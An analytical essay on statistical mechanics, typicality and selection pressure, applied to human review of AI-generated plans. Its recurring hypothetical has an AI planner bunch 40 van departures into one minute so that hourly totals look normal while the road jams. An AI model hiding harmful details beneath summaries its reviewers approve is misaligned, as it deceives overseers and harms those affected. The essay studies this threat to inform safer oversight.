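# Why optimized actions can defeat coarse-grained predictions, and what this means for reviewing AI plans

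## Coarse predictions and the review of plans

A coarse-grained prediction uses a few summary quantities to predict something about a large system and ignores the remaining detail. Engineers calculate the pressure in a gas tank from the temperature, volume and amount of gas, without knowing where the molecules are. Meteorologists forecast rain for a district without tracking individual drops, and banks set money aside for bad loans without knowing which borrowers will default. These predictions succeed because nearly all the detailed arrangements that fit the summary lead to the same large-scale result.

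A prediction based on a summary can hold for nearly all the detailed states that fit the summary and still fail for a few. These exceptions rarely occur by chance, but someone who chooses the details could choose one, and anyone who had checked only the summary would have no warning. This matters for AI safety because some proposals for using powerful AI have it write plans that people then approve or reject. If those people see only an outline, they are in the same position as the engineer with the pressure gauge, except that the AI has chosen the details they can't see.

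### A gas, a forecast and a pool of loans

A cubic meter of office air holds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody can predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions, yet *Prediction* (2010) points out that the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, describes the air well. The law uses only the pressure p, the volume V, the amount of gas n, the temperature T and a constant R.

In physics, a microstate is a complete description of a system. For a simple gas, that means six numbers per molecule, three for its position and three for its momentum. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same summary description. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of all the microstates with the same energy, volume and number of particles. Each such summary quantity is a coarse variable. Coarse-graining means replacing the full detail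 with the coarse variables and predicting from those alone.

A few numbers are enough to describe a gas because measuring a large-scale quantity such as pressure in effect averages over a vast number of molecules, and their individual differences cancel out. The gas law works because an enormous number of microstates behave alike, which is a fact about the gas. Baldovin and colleagues reject the view that we use coarse descriptions because we cannot see the molecules. A physicist who knew every molecule's position and momentum would find the gas law just as valid, and would keep using it because it is convenient.

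However, "nearly all microstates" needs a measure, because positions and momenta vary continuously and microstates can't simply be counted. The usual choice for an isolated gas spreads probability evenly over the microstates with a given energy, but what counts as even depends on the variable used. If a molecule's speed lies between zero and a maximum, spreading probability evenly over speeds gives it a one in two chance of moving at less than half the maximum. Spreading it evenly over kinetic energies, which grow with the square of the speed, gives a one in four chance. Baldovin and colleagues raise this problem against treating the even spread as the neutral choice. For a gas, physicists want a distribution that the motion itself leaves unchanged, which rules out many candidates. The probability distribution used to measure "nearly all" is called the reference distribution, and any claim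 about nearly all microstates depends on one, even if it is unstated.

Weather forecasts follow the same pattern with much larger pieces. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a global model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. Turbulence, cloud formation and rising plumes of warm air are often smaller than a box, so the model cannot track them individually. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which covers the version in operation since May 2026, explains that the model instead uses each box's average wind, temperature, humidity and water content to compute the combined effect of everything smaller than the box. The model's output is also an average, and ECMWF warns forecasters not to read it as the weather at an exact spot.

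An average can hide large local differences. ECMWF's *Point Rainfall (from "ecPoint")* gives the example of a storm in Northern Ireland in July 2018. Over twelve hours, rainfall in one grid box averaged about 17 mm, so a perfect forecast for that box would have been 17 mm. But totals within the box ranged from about 2 mm to about 60 mm, and some places had flash floods, which 17 mm of rain would probably not have caused. In southern Spain that same year, rainfall within a single grid box ranged from none to roughly 350 mm.

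ECMWF responded with a second product, which gives the probability of each rainfall total at a point inside the box. To build it, the forecasters compared a year of short-range forecasts with rain-gauge readings and recorded, for each type of weather, how far the readings spread around the predicted average. The resulting probabilities apply to a gauge placed at random in the box. That random placement is a reference distribution, and in this case users can find it in the manual.

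A bank cannot know what it will lose on its loans in a given year, but it can forecast the average loss without knowing the microstate, which is the full list of who defaults, when, and for how much. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula that banking supervisors adopted, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the amount outstanding at default, times the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. If the portfolio consists of many fairly small loans, the accidents of individual borrowers tend to cancel out, and only risks that hit many borrowers together, such as a recession, still matter for the total. Under the committee's current rules, in the chapter *IRB approach*, banks that use their own risk estimates must therefore sort retail loans into pools of similar loans and estimate a default rate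 for each pool. Each pool must be large enough to give a meaningful estimate.

### The case for coarse models of agents

Some people who think about AI safety want to extend this way of predicting to AI agents themselves. They start from a property that Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility. A system has this property if no calculation yields its later state faster than running the system step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found that this property does not always rule out prediction.

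Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every tick, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a summary symbol, and looked for a new rule that would update the summaries correctly. They found one for 240 of the 256. For instance, rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random, but if its cells are grouped in threes and we record only whether all three are 1, the record follows rule 128, whose behavior is very simple. Even rule 110, which can simulate any computer and has no general shortcut for predicting its behavior, has a predictable coarse version, although Israeli and Goldenfeld grant that this version is trivial.

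The advocates argue that an AI agent acting in the world is probably irreducible in the same sense, as ecosystems and brains seem to be. If so, the most efficient way to learn in detail what it will do is to run it there, and studying its inner circuits may well take too long to help. When biologists and economists have managed to predict complex systems under unfamiliar conditions, they have generally used coarse models. An ecologist cannot predict which tree will fill a gap in the canopy but can predict roughly what mix of species the forest will have. Ronald Fisher's argument that most sexually reproducing species should produce equal numbers of males and females does not depend on the life of any particular animal. On this view, a simple safety measure that designers can justify with a little game theory, such as a limit on the actions open to an agent, is more likely to hold up in new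 situations than one that depends on understanding every part of the machine. The advocates admit that coarse models predict few things, and often only the direction of a change.

Israeli and Goldenfeld required the coarse rule for an automaton to give the right answer from every possible starting row, whereas the gas law holds from nearly every starting state, but not all.

### Reviewing a plan from its outline

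Plans also have microstates and macrostates. A plan's microstate specifies every detail, including each order, payment and message and when it goes out. An outline describes a macrostate, because a great many fully detailed plans fit it. Coarse review means approving or rejecting a plan based on its summary and the outcome predicted from that summary.

People routinely review long plans, such as a plan for a factory, without reading every step, mostly because they lack the time. This observation rests on common experience more than on measurement. For some tasks the length doesn't matter because a machine can do the checking, as when a program is run against its tests. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) argues that AI agents in ordinary institutions seldom have a ready-made checker for their tasks. It proposes turning a person's half-specified purpose into documents that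 people can inspect and that bind what the system then does. A more detailed document binds the system more tightly, but fewer people will read all of it.

Interest in reviewing plans also comes from proposals to divide the work among several systems. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, contrasts a single opaque agent that both plans and acts with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, generative models draft a variety of plans on request, and other systems criticize and compare the drafts and discard most of them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler intends this for large undertakings, such as developing a drug or deploying a communication system. He thinks it is safer because the planner must produce plans that other systems can act on and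 that people, with some caveats, can interpret. Reviewers have good reason to reject a badly explained plan. The researcher known as Davidad has proposed a similar design, the Open Agency Architecture, and *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* sets out steps toward a first working version.

Neither the division of labor nor the monitoring requires coarse review, since Drexler's critics could in principle go through a plan line by line. But separating the planner from the people who judge its plans doesn't determine how much detail those people see, and if a plan is long enough, the human judges will be working from a summary.

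### Ten thousand vans

Suppose a depot sends out 10,000 vans over 1,000 minutes. All of them use the same access road, which jams if 40 or more leave in the same minute. An AI planner writes the schedule. A human reviewer sees only how many vans leave in each hour, and approves or rejects the schedule based on those totals.

The microstate is the full schedule, which gives a departure minute for every van. The hourly totals are the coarse variables, and all the schedules that share them make up one macrostate. The reference distribution is the simplest available, in which each van's departure minute is chosen independently and uniformly at random. The reviewer sees unremarkable totals and predicts that the road will stay clear.

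The planner could move departures from the surrounding minutes so that 40 vans leave together at, say, 10:17. The total for that hour and every other number on the reviewer's sheet would stay the same.

A real depot manager would have a clerk at the gate and could ask for the schedule by the minute. The example deliberately leaves out both. Its advantage is that we can count everything in it, including how far a planner has to depart from the lottery to produce a jam.

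### The argument in five premises

The worry about coarse review, stated in full, runs as follows.

1. The coarse prediction holds for nearly all microstates that fit the summary.
2. A planner's choice is not a random draw from those microstates.
3. The planner can find an atypical microstate, one outside the well-behaved majority, and bring it about.
4. The reviewer cannot see that the planner has done so.
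5. The planner has a reason to do so.

Therefore a planner can obtain approval for a plan whose outcome is not the one that the reviewer predicted from the summary.

ECMWF's point rainfall forecasts assume a gauge placed at random in the grid box, and its forecasters tell users that a chosen site can differ from a random one. They add that when steady rain blows over hills too small for the model, a person who knows the terrain can expect the high totals on the windward side and the low ones in the lee. The published odds would not apply to a site picked on that knowledge. Local knowledge gives no such help in a summer shower over an inland plain.

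Finding and producing an exceptional microstate is much harder than merely choosing non-randomly. The classic example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a tiny door between two halves of a box to sort the fast molecules from the slow ones. The van planner has an easier task because it writes the schedule and the drivers follow it.

Whether the reviewer can notice depends on what the reviewer is shown. In the van example, we assume the reviewer sees only a sheet of hourly totals, which does not show the time 10:17.

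The planner may want the jam itself, or it may have a harmless aim, such as quicker loading, that is easier to achieve when vans leave in bunches. Banking supervisors assume that the people who fill in the details can have their own motives. The Basel Committee lets a bank use several rating systems for the same class of loans, but forbids it to assign borrowers among them in order to reduce the capital it must hold, which the rules call cherry-picking. The parallel with the vans is loose, because the bank chooses how to sort its borrowers, not which of them will default.

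If all five premises hold, the road can jam even when the reviewer has not blundered. Every total on the sheet may be correct, and inferring a clear road from ordinary totals is the same kind of reasoning that works well for physicists and bankers.

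## What "typical" means, and why it does not cover chosen states

The coarse prediction is right for nearly all the microstates that fit the summary, and the case against coarse review accepts this. Physicists have the best-developed account of why, and Ludwig Boltzmann worked out most of it in the late nineteenth century. Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box, and someone removes the partition. The gas spreads through the whole box and stays spread. This is puzzling, because the laws that govern the molecules work equally well forward and backward in time. If we filmed the gas spreading and ran the film in reverse, every molecule would still be obeying those laws.

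### How rare the exceptions are

Boltzmann's answer is based on counting microstates, as Lebowitz (2007) explains for this gas in *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior*. While the partition is in place, every molecule has to be on the left. Once it is gone, each molecule can be on either side, so the volume of available microstates grows by a factor of about 2ᴺ for N molecules. (Volume here means volume in the space of all positions and momenta, the usual reference distribution for a gas.) For one mole of gas, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules, this factor is far greater than the number of protons needed to fill the known universe.

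Almost all of that volume belongs to microstates with about half the molecules on each side. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, considers a gas of 10²⁰ molecules. Microstates that look noticeably uneven make up roughly one part in a number written as 1 followed by 10²⁰ zeros. The gas would fail to spread out evenly only if its laws of motion or its starting arrangement were very peculiar.

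Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas as a constant times the logarithm of the volume of its macrostate. Under this definition, the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, means that microstates move into larger macrostates, not smaller ones. Lebowitz calls this behavior typical, meaning that for a given macrostate and period of time, the fraction of microstates from which entropy falls shrinks exponentially toward zero as the number of molecules grows. But some exceptions always remain. If all the molecules are moving left when the partition is removed, the gas will crowd toward the left wall before it spreads.

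This also works for systems with far fewer than 10²³ parts. Lebowitz points out that someone who tries a thousand times will in practice never see an event with probability 2⁻ᴺ, whether N is a hundred or 10²³. This matters for reviewing plans because a plan may have only a few hundred separate details.

Goldstein adds that typicality is a cruder idea than probability. The measure is used only to show that the exceptions are few enough to ignore, so it makes no difference whether some other set of microstates has measure 1/2 or 3/4. He also requires the measure to be natural, meaning that people could have agreed on it before considering the phenomenon they wanted to explain.

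### Loschmidt's reversal

Josef Loschmidt, a contemporary of Boltzmann, found a way to describe some of the exceptions exactly. In his thought experiment, the gas spreads for an hour, and then the velocity of every molecule is reversed at the same instant, with its position unchanged. Each molecule retraces its path, and an hour later the whole gas is back in the left half of the box.

At the moment of the reversal, none of the coarse variables changes. The density is the same everywhere because no molecule has moved, and the temperature and pressure are the same because no molecule has changed speed. So two microstates can have the same values for every coarse variable and still have very different futures.

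Bricmont (2019), in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, shows how few of these reversed states there are. A set of microstates keeps the same volume as it moves (Liouville's theorem), and reversing the velocities doesn't change the volume either. The reversed states therefore take up no more volume than the left-half states they came from, which is about 2⁻ᴺ of the volume of all the evenly spread states.

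Boltzmann replied that he claimed only that most states behave properly. Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics whom Weinstein cites in *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022), interprets him as saying that Loschmidt's states are so improbable that they are practically impossible. This is a good answer if the states arise by chance, but Loschmidt gave a recipe for producing them. If somebody can follow it, the odds of drawing such a state at random have no bearing on how often it will occur.

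People can reverse all the velocities in a computer simulation. Lebowitz describes a simulation by Levesque and Verlet of 900 interacting particles, half colored white and half black. The researchers used integer arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors, and reversed all the velocities after 20,000 steps. The particles returned exactly to their starting arrangement. In a simulation of a different model gas, a small error in the reversal prevented the return, and the entropy stayed at its maximum.

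Lebowitz concludes that no experimenter could reverse a real gas for any significant time. The reversal would have to be perfect, and the slightest outside disturbance would turn the state back into an ordinary one. (Maxwell's demon avoids this difficulty by steering the molecules as they move.) The prediction for a real gas therefore holds both because exceptional states are rare and because nobody can produce them deliberately. The counting argument establishes only that they are rare.

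### A ring of colored balls

The mathematician Mark Kac devised a model simple enough to work out by hand. Place 1,000 white balls at equal distances around a circle, and put markers in 100 of the gaps between them. At each step, every ball moves one place clockwise, and any ball that passes a marker switches between white and black. The summary consists of the number of markers and the share of balls that are white.

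Someone who knows only that one gap in ten has a marker would expect a tenth of the white balls to turn black at each step, and a tenth of the black balls to turn white. If W is the white share and B the black share, the next white share is 0.9W + 0.1B and the next black share is 0.1W + 0.9B. The difference W − B therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size at each step. It starts at 1, so after t steps it is 0.8ᵗ, and the white share is (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2.

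If we place the markers at random, this formula very closely matches the average result. A single ring of this size is usually within a few percentage points of it. If we instead put a marker in every tenth gap, the density of markers is the same but the result is completely different.

| Steps | White balls, markers placed at random (average) | White balls, marker in every tenth gap |
|---|---|---|
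| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 66% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 0% |
| 15 | 52% | 50% |
| 20 | 51% | 100% |

In the regular ring, every ball passes exactly one marker in the first ten steps, so all are black after step ten. Each passes one more in the next ten steps and turns white again, and this cycle repeats forever.

After five steps the regular ring has 500 white balls and 500 black ones, so it looks fully mixed if we consider only the white share. The coarse rule predicts that 50 balls of each color will change at the next step, leaving the share at half. But all 100 balls about to pass a marker are white, because the markers are ten gaps apart and no ball has had time to reach a second one. The white share drops by another ten points and keeps dropping until no white balls are left. The coarse rule assumes that a ball's color is unrelated to whether a marker lies just ahead of it. This is close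 enough to true when the markers are placed randomly, but we can't check it from the white share alone.

One objection to this example is that a planner who arranges the markers is changing the physics rather than choosing a state. This follows if, as in *Boltzmann, Gibbs and the Concept of Equilibrium* (Lavis, 2007), the markers are part of the ring's laws of motion and the microstate is the colors of the balls. But a planner can get a similar result by choosing only the colors. The planner leaves the markers where chance put them and paints each ball white if the next 20 gaps ahead of it contain an even number of markers, and black if they contain an odd number. The ring will generally look well mixed, with about half the balls white, but 20 steps later every ball will be white. For any given set of markers, exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible colorings does this.

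The coarse prediction also holds only for a limited time. After 1,000 steps, every ball has gone once around the circle and passed all 100 markers. Because 100 is even, every ball is white again, wherever the markers are. (With an odd number of markers, this would take two trips.) A gas in a sealed box would eventually make a similar return, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe, so physicists can ignore it. For a smaller system, we have to say how long a claim about nearly all microstates holds.

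### Spin echoes

Physicists have done something close to Loschmidt's reversal in the laboratory, using atomic nuclei instead of a gas. Erwin Hahn reported the effect, called the spin echo, in 1950. Many nuclei behave like tiny spinning magnets. In a strong magnetic field, a pulse of radio waves can set them rotating in step, and a coil around the sample picks up their combined signal. The field is slightly stronger in some parts of the sample than in others, so some nuclei rotate faster and they drift out of step. The signal fades as they do, but a second pulse then brings it back.

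The simplest version works like a race on a circular track. The runners start together and spread out because their speeds differ. If they all turn around at the same moment and each keeps the same speed, the fastest have the farthest to go back, so they all reach the starting line together.

Just before the second pulse, the signal strength, which is the coarse variable, is close to zero. It would be just as low in a sample whose nuclei pointed in random directions. But the pulse produces an echo only in the first sample.

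Philosophers and physicists disagree about what this shows about coarse-grained entropy, which is calculated only from the coarse variables. This entropy rose while the signal faded and fell when it came back, which seems to violate the second law. One response is that coarse-grained entropy was the wrong quantity to use, because the order remained in the relation between each nucleus's speed and its position, which the coarse description left out. The interventionist view holds that systems become truly disordered only when outside disturbances destroy such hidden relations. Lavis (2005), in *Boltzmann and Gibbs*, names Ridderbos and Redhead as recent defenders of this view.

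Lebowitz thinks the second law does not need an explanation based on imperfect isolation. He treats the spin echo as one of the special cases in which people can in effect produce a reversed state. He notes that the return to order is brief, and that total entropy, including that of the apparatus that delivers the pulse, still rises. The dispute is about how to define entropy and what makes it rise. Its outcome doesn't matter for coarse review, because in either case a person who knew only the strength of the signal before the second pulse could not have predicted the echo.

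### Why counting is not enough

Some critics accept the numbers but deny that they explain why gases spread. Roman Frigg, Charlotte Werndl and David Lavis have all criticized explanations from typicality. Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) calls the approach a peculiar way to avoid the problem of interpreting probabilities, because it tries to do without probabilities.

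The large number of mixed colorings can't by itself explain why a ring with random markers becomes mixed. We also need to know how the balls change color. By Lavis's figures, 99.999% of the possible colorings of 1,000 balls have between 430 and 570 white balls. Removing all the markers doesn't change the possible colorings, so nearly all of them are still about half white, but a ring that starts all white now stays that way forever.

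Lavis makes a more general version of this objection. Suppose we pick a system's microstate at random from some macrostate. If most microstates there lead to a larger macrostate, the system will probably move to one. But its microstate on arrival is not a random pick from the new macrostate, because the laws of motion determined it. Even if most microstates in the new macrostate lead to a still larger one, that doesn't show that this one will. Lavis writes that associating probabilities with measure "without random selection is not adequate to close the argument."

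His simulation of a larger ring shows that this matters in practice. The ring had 10,000 places and 509 randomly placed markers, and nearly all the balls started out the same color. A band around the half-and-half point contains 99.999% of all possible colorings. If the time spent in a set of colorings were proportional to the set's size, the ring would have been inside the band for almost the whole run. It was inside for only 4,658 of 10,000 steps. The ring still stayed fairly close to half and half for most of the run, roughly as the coarse rule predicts, but the size of the band was a poor guide to how much time the ring spent inside it.

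Defenders of Boltzmann reply that the laws of motion would have to be extraordinarily special to keep a gas out of a region that takes up nearly all the available volume. Lebowitz argues that in a realistic gas, the motion stretches and folds a set of microstates until it is spread almost evenly through the macrostate, so the gas's history no longer affects its large-scale future. Oscar Lanford proved this for a thin gas over short times. Bricmont admits that nobody has shown it with any generality for natural systems. The reply is therefore a reasonable conjecture about the motion of real gases, supported by a great deal of successful physics, but we can't apply it to another system just because that system has many parts.

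The van schedule does not have this problem because whether the access road jams depends directly on how many vans leave in each minute. Counting schedules therefore gives the share that cause a jam. For a plan to launch a drug or reorganize a supply chain, a reviewer would also need to know how the details produce the outcome, which they could not learn by counting possible plans.

### Who chose the measure

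The choice of measure, or reference distribution, also needs a defense. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (Werndl 2013) examines Itamar Pitowsky's attempt to derive the right measure from counting. Pitowsky starts with finite strings of zeros and ones and gives equal weight to all strings of the same length. He then extends this to infinite strings and reads each one as a binary number between 0 and 1, which gives a uniform distribution over that interval.

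Werndl replies that other ways of turning strings into numbers give different measures. One of them puts more weight near 0 and 1, so that numbers below 0.1 get about 20% of the total instead of 10%. Mathematicians also use this measure for the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x), because the map leaves this measure unchanged but distorts the even spread. The right measure therefore depends on how the system moves. But requiring that the motion leave the measure unchanged does not always single out one measure, because every measure meets that requirement in a system where nothing moves.

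Bricmont defends the even spread for a gas on different grounds. He says a probability expresses a reasonable judgment based on the information we have. If we know only an isolated gas's energy, we have no reason to favor one microstate over another, and the even spread is the distribution that adds no information of our own. He compares this to a coin that looks symmetrical. We can reasonably expect about half heads, and if a thousand tosses all come up tails, our reasoning was still valid but our assumption about the coin was probably wrong. He adds that only further knowledge about the gas, such as an outside force acting on it, would lead us to expect something else.

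Werndl's own defense starts from an argument by David Malament and Sandy Zabell that nobody can prepare a gas accurately enough to single out a very fine set of microstates. Shifting a region of microstates by a tiny distance should therefore hardly change the chance that the experimenter's preparation lands in it. Given this and a few other conditions, Werndl shows that the standard measure is a sound guide to which behavior is typical. She considers it a strength that experimenters don't have to produce the even spread itself and can prepare a gas in many different ways, as long as none of them is too precise.

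Both defenses work well for a gas in a laboratory but fail when a planner fills in the details. Bricmont's even spread represents a lack of further information, but a reviewer who knows that somebody chose the schedule, possibly for a purpose, has more to go on. Werndl's argument assumes that the person who prepares the system can't aim precisely, but a planner that sets a departure minute for every van can aim perfectly. It can pick the schedule in which 40 vans leave at 10:17 and have no chance of picking the nearly identical one in which a few leave a minute later.

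Defenders of typicality already accept a similar point. *Probability as typicality* concedes that typicality alone is not enough to decide whether a given starting state belongs to the well-behaved set. Some arrangements of a simple model gas will never look evenly spread. These are rare under the measure, but *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* (2019) notes that they are easy to construct.

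So the fact that nearly all schedules with these hourly totals keep the road clear supports a prediction only if the schedule came from something like the lottery, or from a process that had nothing to do with jams. A clerk might assign the minutes in alphabetical order of the drivers' surnames, ten vans to a minute. This is not a lottery either, and the road will stay clear, but we know that from how the clerk works, not from the number of possible schedules.

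## How much selection an atypical outcome requires

When a planner writes the van schedule, the lottery no longer describes how the schedule is made, but it is still a useful baseline. We can measure how far the planner's choices depart from the lottery and ask how large a departure each outcome needs. Crowding a gas into half of its box would take more selection than anyone could apply, while jamming the road takes very little.

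### Measuring selection

Let Q(x) be the probability that the lottery produces a particular schedule x, and P(x) the probability that the planner does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far P departs from Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

For each schedule, we divide the planner's probability by the lottery's and take the logarithm. The selection pressure is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the planner chooses each schedule. It is zero if the planner chooses exactly as the lottery does, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms or in bits with base-2 logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. If the planner picks one van's departure at random from the first 500 minutes instead of all 1,000, each of those minutes becomes twice as likely, and the pressure is one bit.

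Suppose an event has probability p in the lottery and the planner wants to make it certain. The method that requires the least selection is to discard every schedule in which the event doesn't happen and draw at random from the rest. Each remaining schedule becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so this takes exactly ln(1/p) nats of selection. Any other method takes more, because it also favors some of the remaining schedules over others. Making a one in a million event certain takes 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. For a gas of N molecules, the chance that all of them are in the left half of the box is 2⁻ᴺ, so putting them there takes one bit per molecule, or about 6 × 10²³ bits for a mole.

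*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a closely related measure of how strongly a process optimizes, proposed by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. We rank the possible outcomes by preference and find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have happened by default. If that probability is one in four, the process has applied two bits of optimization.

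### Choosing among drafts

One way to find an unusual schedule is to generate many random ones and keep the best. AI developers do this with language models and call it best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, and a second program, usually a reward model trained to predict human ratings, scores them and picks the highest-scoring one.

Picking the best of n drafts makes any given feature at most n times as likely, no matter how the drafts are scored. If each draft has probability p of containing the feature, the chance that at least one of the n drafts contains it is at most np. The chosen draft is one of the n, so its chance of containing the feature is also at most np.

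We can find the selection pressure by ranking all possible drafts by score and giving each a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n drafts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is at most n. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) points out that the choice quickly concentrates at the top as n grows. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the best 1% of all possible drafts nearly half the time.

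Averaging the logarithm of that density gives a pressure of ln n − (n−1)/n nats. Many researchers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can at most make the better answer certain, which is a pressure of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when drafts rarely repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same bound under less restrictive conditions.

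Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts thus takes at most 5.9 nats of selection, and choosing the best of a million takes at most 12.8. Multiplying the number of drafts by a thousand adds only about 7 nats, so a planner that can only choose among random drafts is fairly weak.

### Moving an average

Many of the numbers that reviewers see are averages or totals. The simplest example is the share of heads among N fair coins. In the reference distribution, this coarse variable has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which shrinks as N grows because the random variations of individual coins tend to cancel out.

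A quantity is sub-Gaussian with spread σ if its extreme values are, roughly, at least as rare as those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A planner that applies K nats of selection can shift the mean of such a quantity by at most σ√(2K).

The proof starts from a standard inequality for KL divergence, which bounds λ times the shift in the mean by K + ln E[exp(λ(X − μ))] for any positive λ. Here μ is the old mean and E averages over the reference distribution. For a sub-Gaussian quantity, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. The shift is therefore at most K/λ + λσ²/2, which equals σ√(2K) when λ = √(2K)/σ. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot get around this limit, because the limit depends only on the tails of the reference distribution.

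For the coins, σ is 1/(2√N), so moving the share of heads from 50% to 55% takes at least 0.005N nats. A planner can almost reach this minimum by weighting every coin to land heads 55% of the time, which takes 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9, or about 0.00501 nats per coin.

| Number of coins | Cost of moving the average to 55% heads | Average share of heads in the best of 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 66% |
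| 10,000 | 50 nats | 51.6% |
| 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁰ nats | 50.0000000005% |

The last column follows from the bell curve. The highest of 1,000 random values drawn from it is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that the expected maximum of n values is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean and gets close to this bound for large n. The bound grows very slowly, so generating more drafts raises the expected maximum very little. A planner would have to generate about 10²³ drafts to find one with at least 5,500 heads among 10,000 coins.

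With 10²³ coins, roughly the number of molecules in a few liters of air, reaching 55% heads takes 5 × 10²⁰ nats of selection, which would fill about 90 million one-terabyte drives if written out as data. This is why people can rely on the gas law even when somebody wants it to fail.

With 10,000 coins, however, 50 nats of selection is a lot only for a planner that chooses among random drafts. A person who can reach the table can turn over 500 coins instead. The bound still holds, but a person who sets every coin by hand applies far more than 50 nats. A reviewer who is worried about the share of heads can at least ask for it, since it is a single number that fits easily in a summary.

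### Peaks and thresholds

Under the lottery, an average of ten vans leave per minute, with a standard deviation of a little over three. The probability that 40 or more leave in a particular minute is about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The day has 1,000 such minutes, so the chance of a jam at some point in the day is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Making a jam certain therefore takes about 21 nats, or 30 bits, of selection. Making it happen specifically at 10:17 takes about 40 bits. The jam involves 0.4% of the fleet. About ten vans would have left in that minute anyway, so the planner has to move only 30.

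Choosing among random drafts would still be a poor way to produce a jam. The best of 1,000 drafts has at most a 7 in 10 million chance of containing one, and a planner would need about a billion drafts for an even chance. But a planner that writes the schedule directly doesn't need to search through random drafts.

In the same fleet, a planner could instead try to increase the share of vans that leave in the first half of the day from 50% to 55%. This is the coin problem with N = 10,000. It requires about 72 bits of selection, a little over twice as much as the jam, and affects 500 vans.

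The gap becomes much wider as the operation grows. Suppose a million vans use the same road over 100,000 minutes, still at ten per minute. Shifting 5% of the departures to the first half then requires about 7,200 bits of selection. A jam requires only about 24, fewer than before, because there are more minutes in which one could happen by chance. Even in a large system, averaging makes an outcome predictable only if the outcome depends on many parts, and a jam depends only on the vans in a single minute. If 100,000 vans used the original 1,000 minutes, on a wider road that jammed at 400 departures per minute, each minute would hold ten times as many vans and a jam would require about 360 bits.

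The Kac ring has outcomes that require more selection. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to place 100 markers in 1,000 gaps. Only ten of them, the regular pattern and its rotations, turn every white ball black after ten steps. Selecting one of these ten takes about 460 bits, because the outcome concerns every ball on the ring. Painting the balls so that they all turn white after 20 steps takes 1,000 bits, because only one coloring works.

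In real plans, the damage often depends on a brief extreme, which is much easier to change than the average the reviewer checks. A warehouse can overflow on its busiest day even if its average stock for the year is normal. A company can miss a loan payment because of one bad week in a profitable quarter.

### From the schedule to the road

Any fixed schedule involves much more than 30 bits of selection. The lottery has a 1 in 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular schedule, so choosing one takes about 100,000 bits. This is true of both the schedule with the jam and the clerk's alphabetical one, which is harmless even though it departs very far from the lottery.

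*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. A small change in a model's behavior can concentrate on a scoring error that was already easy to exploit, while a large change can go in a direction where the scoring is accurate. We therefore can't rank planners by danger using only their distance from the reference distribution.

Most of the 100,000 bits have no effect on whether the road jams, because that depends only on how many vans the schedule sends out in each minute. If the planner controls only the first stage, the schedule, and everything after it works as it would have in the lottery, then selection pressure can shrink from one stage to the next but cannot grow. This is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory. Researchers who measure optimization in bits have used this result to describe what an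 agent can do to distant parts of the world.

This holds because the combined pressure on two neighboring stages, A and B, can be calculated in two ways. It equals the pressure on A plus the average pressure on B once A is known. B responds to A in the same way whoever wrote the schedule, so that average is zero and the combined pressure equals the pressure on A. The combined pressure also equals the pressure on B plus the average pressure on A once B is known. This second average can't be negative, so the pressure on B is at most the pressure on A.

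The clerk's schedule guarantees a clear road, but the road would almost certainly have been clear anyway. Of the clerk's 100,000 bits of selection, only about a billionth of a bit affects whether the road is clear. For the other planner, the figure is 30 bits, which is enough to produce the atypical outcome.

This theorem limits any agent that acts through a narrow channel. Suppose a video game accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs per second, and a person plays it for an hour. Their inputs contain 36 million bits. However skilled the player is, they cannot make an event in the game certain unless random inputs would have caused it with a probability of at least 2 to the power of −36 million.

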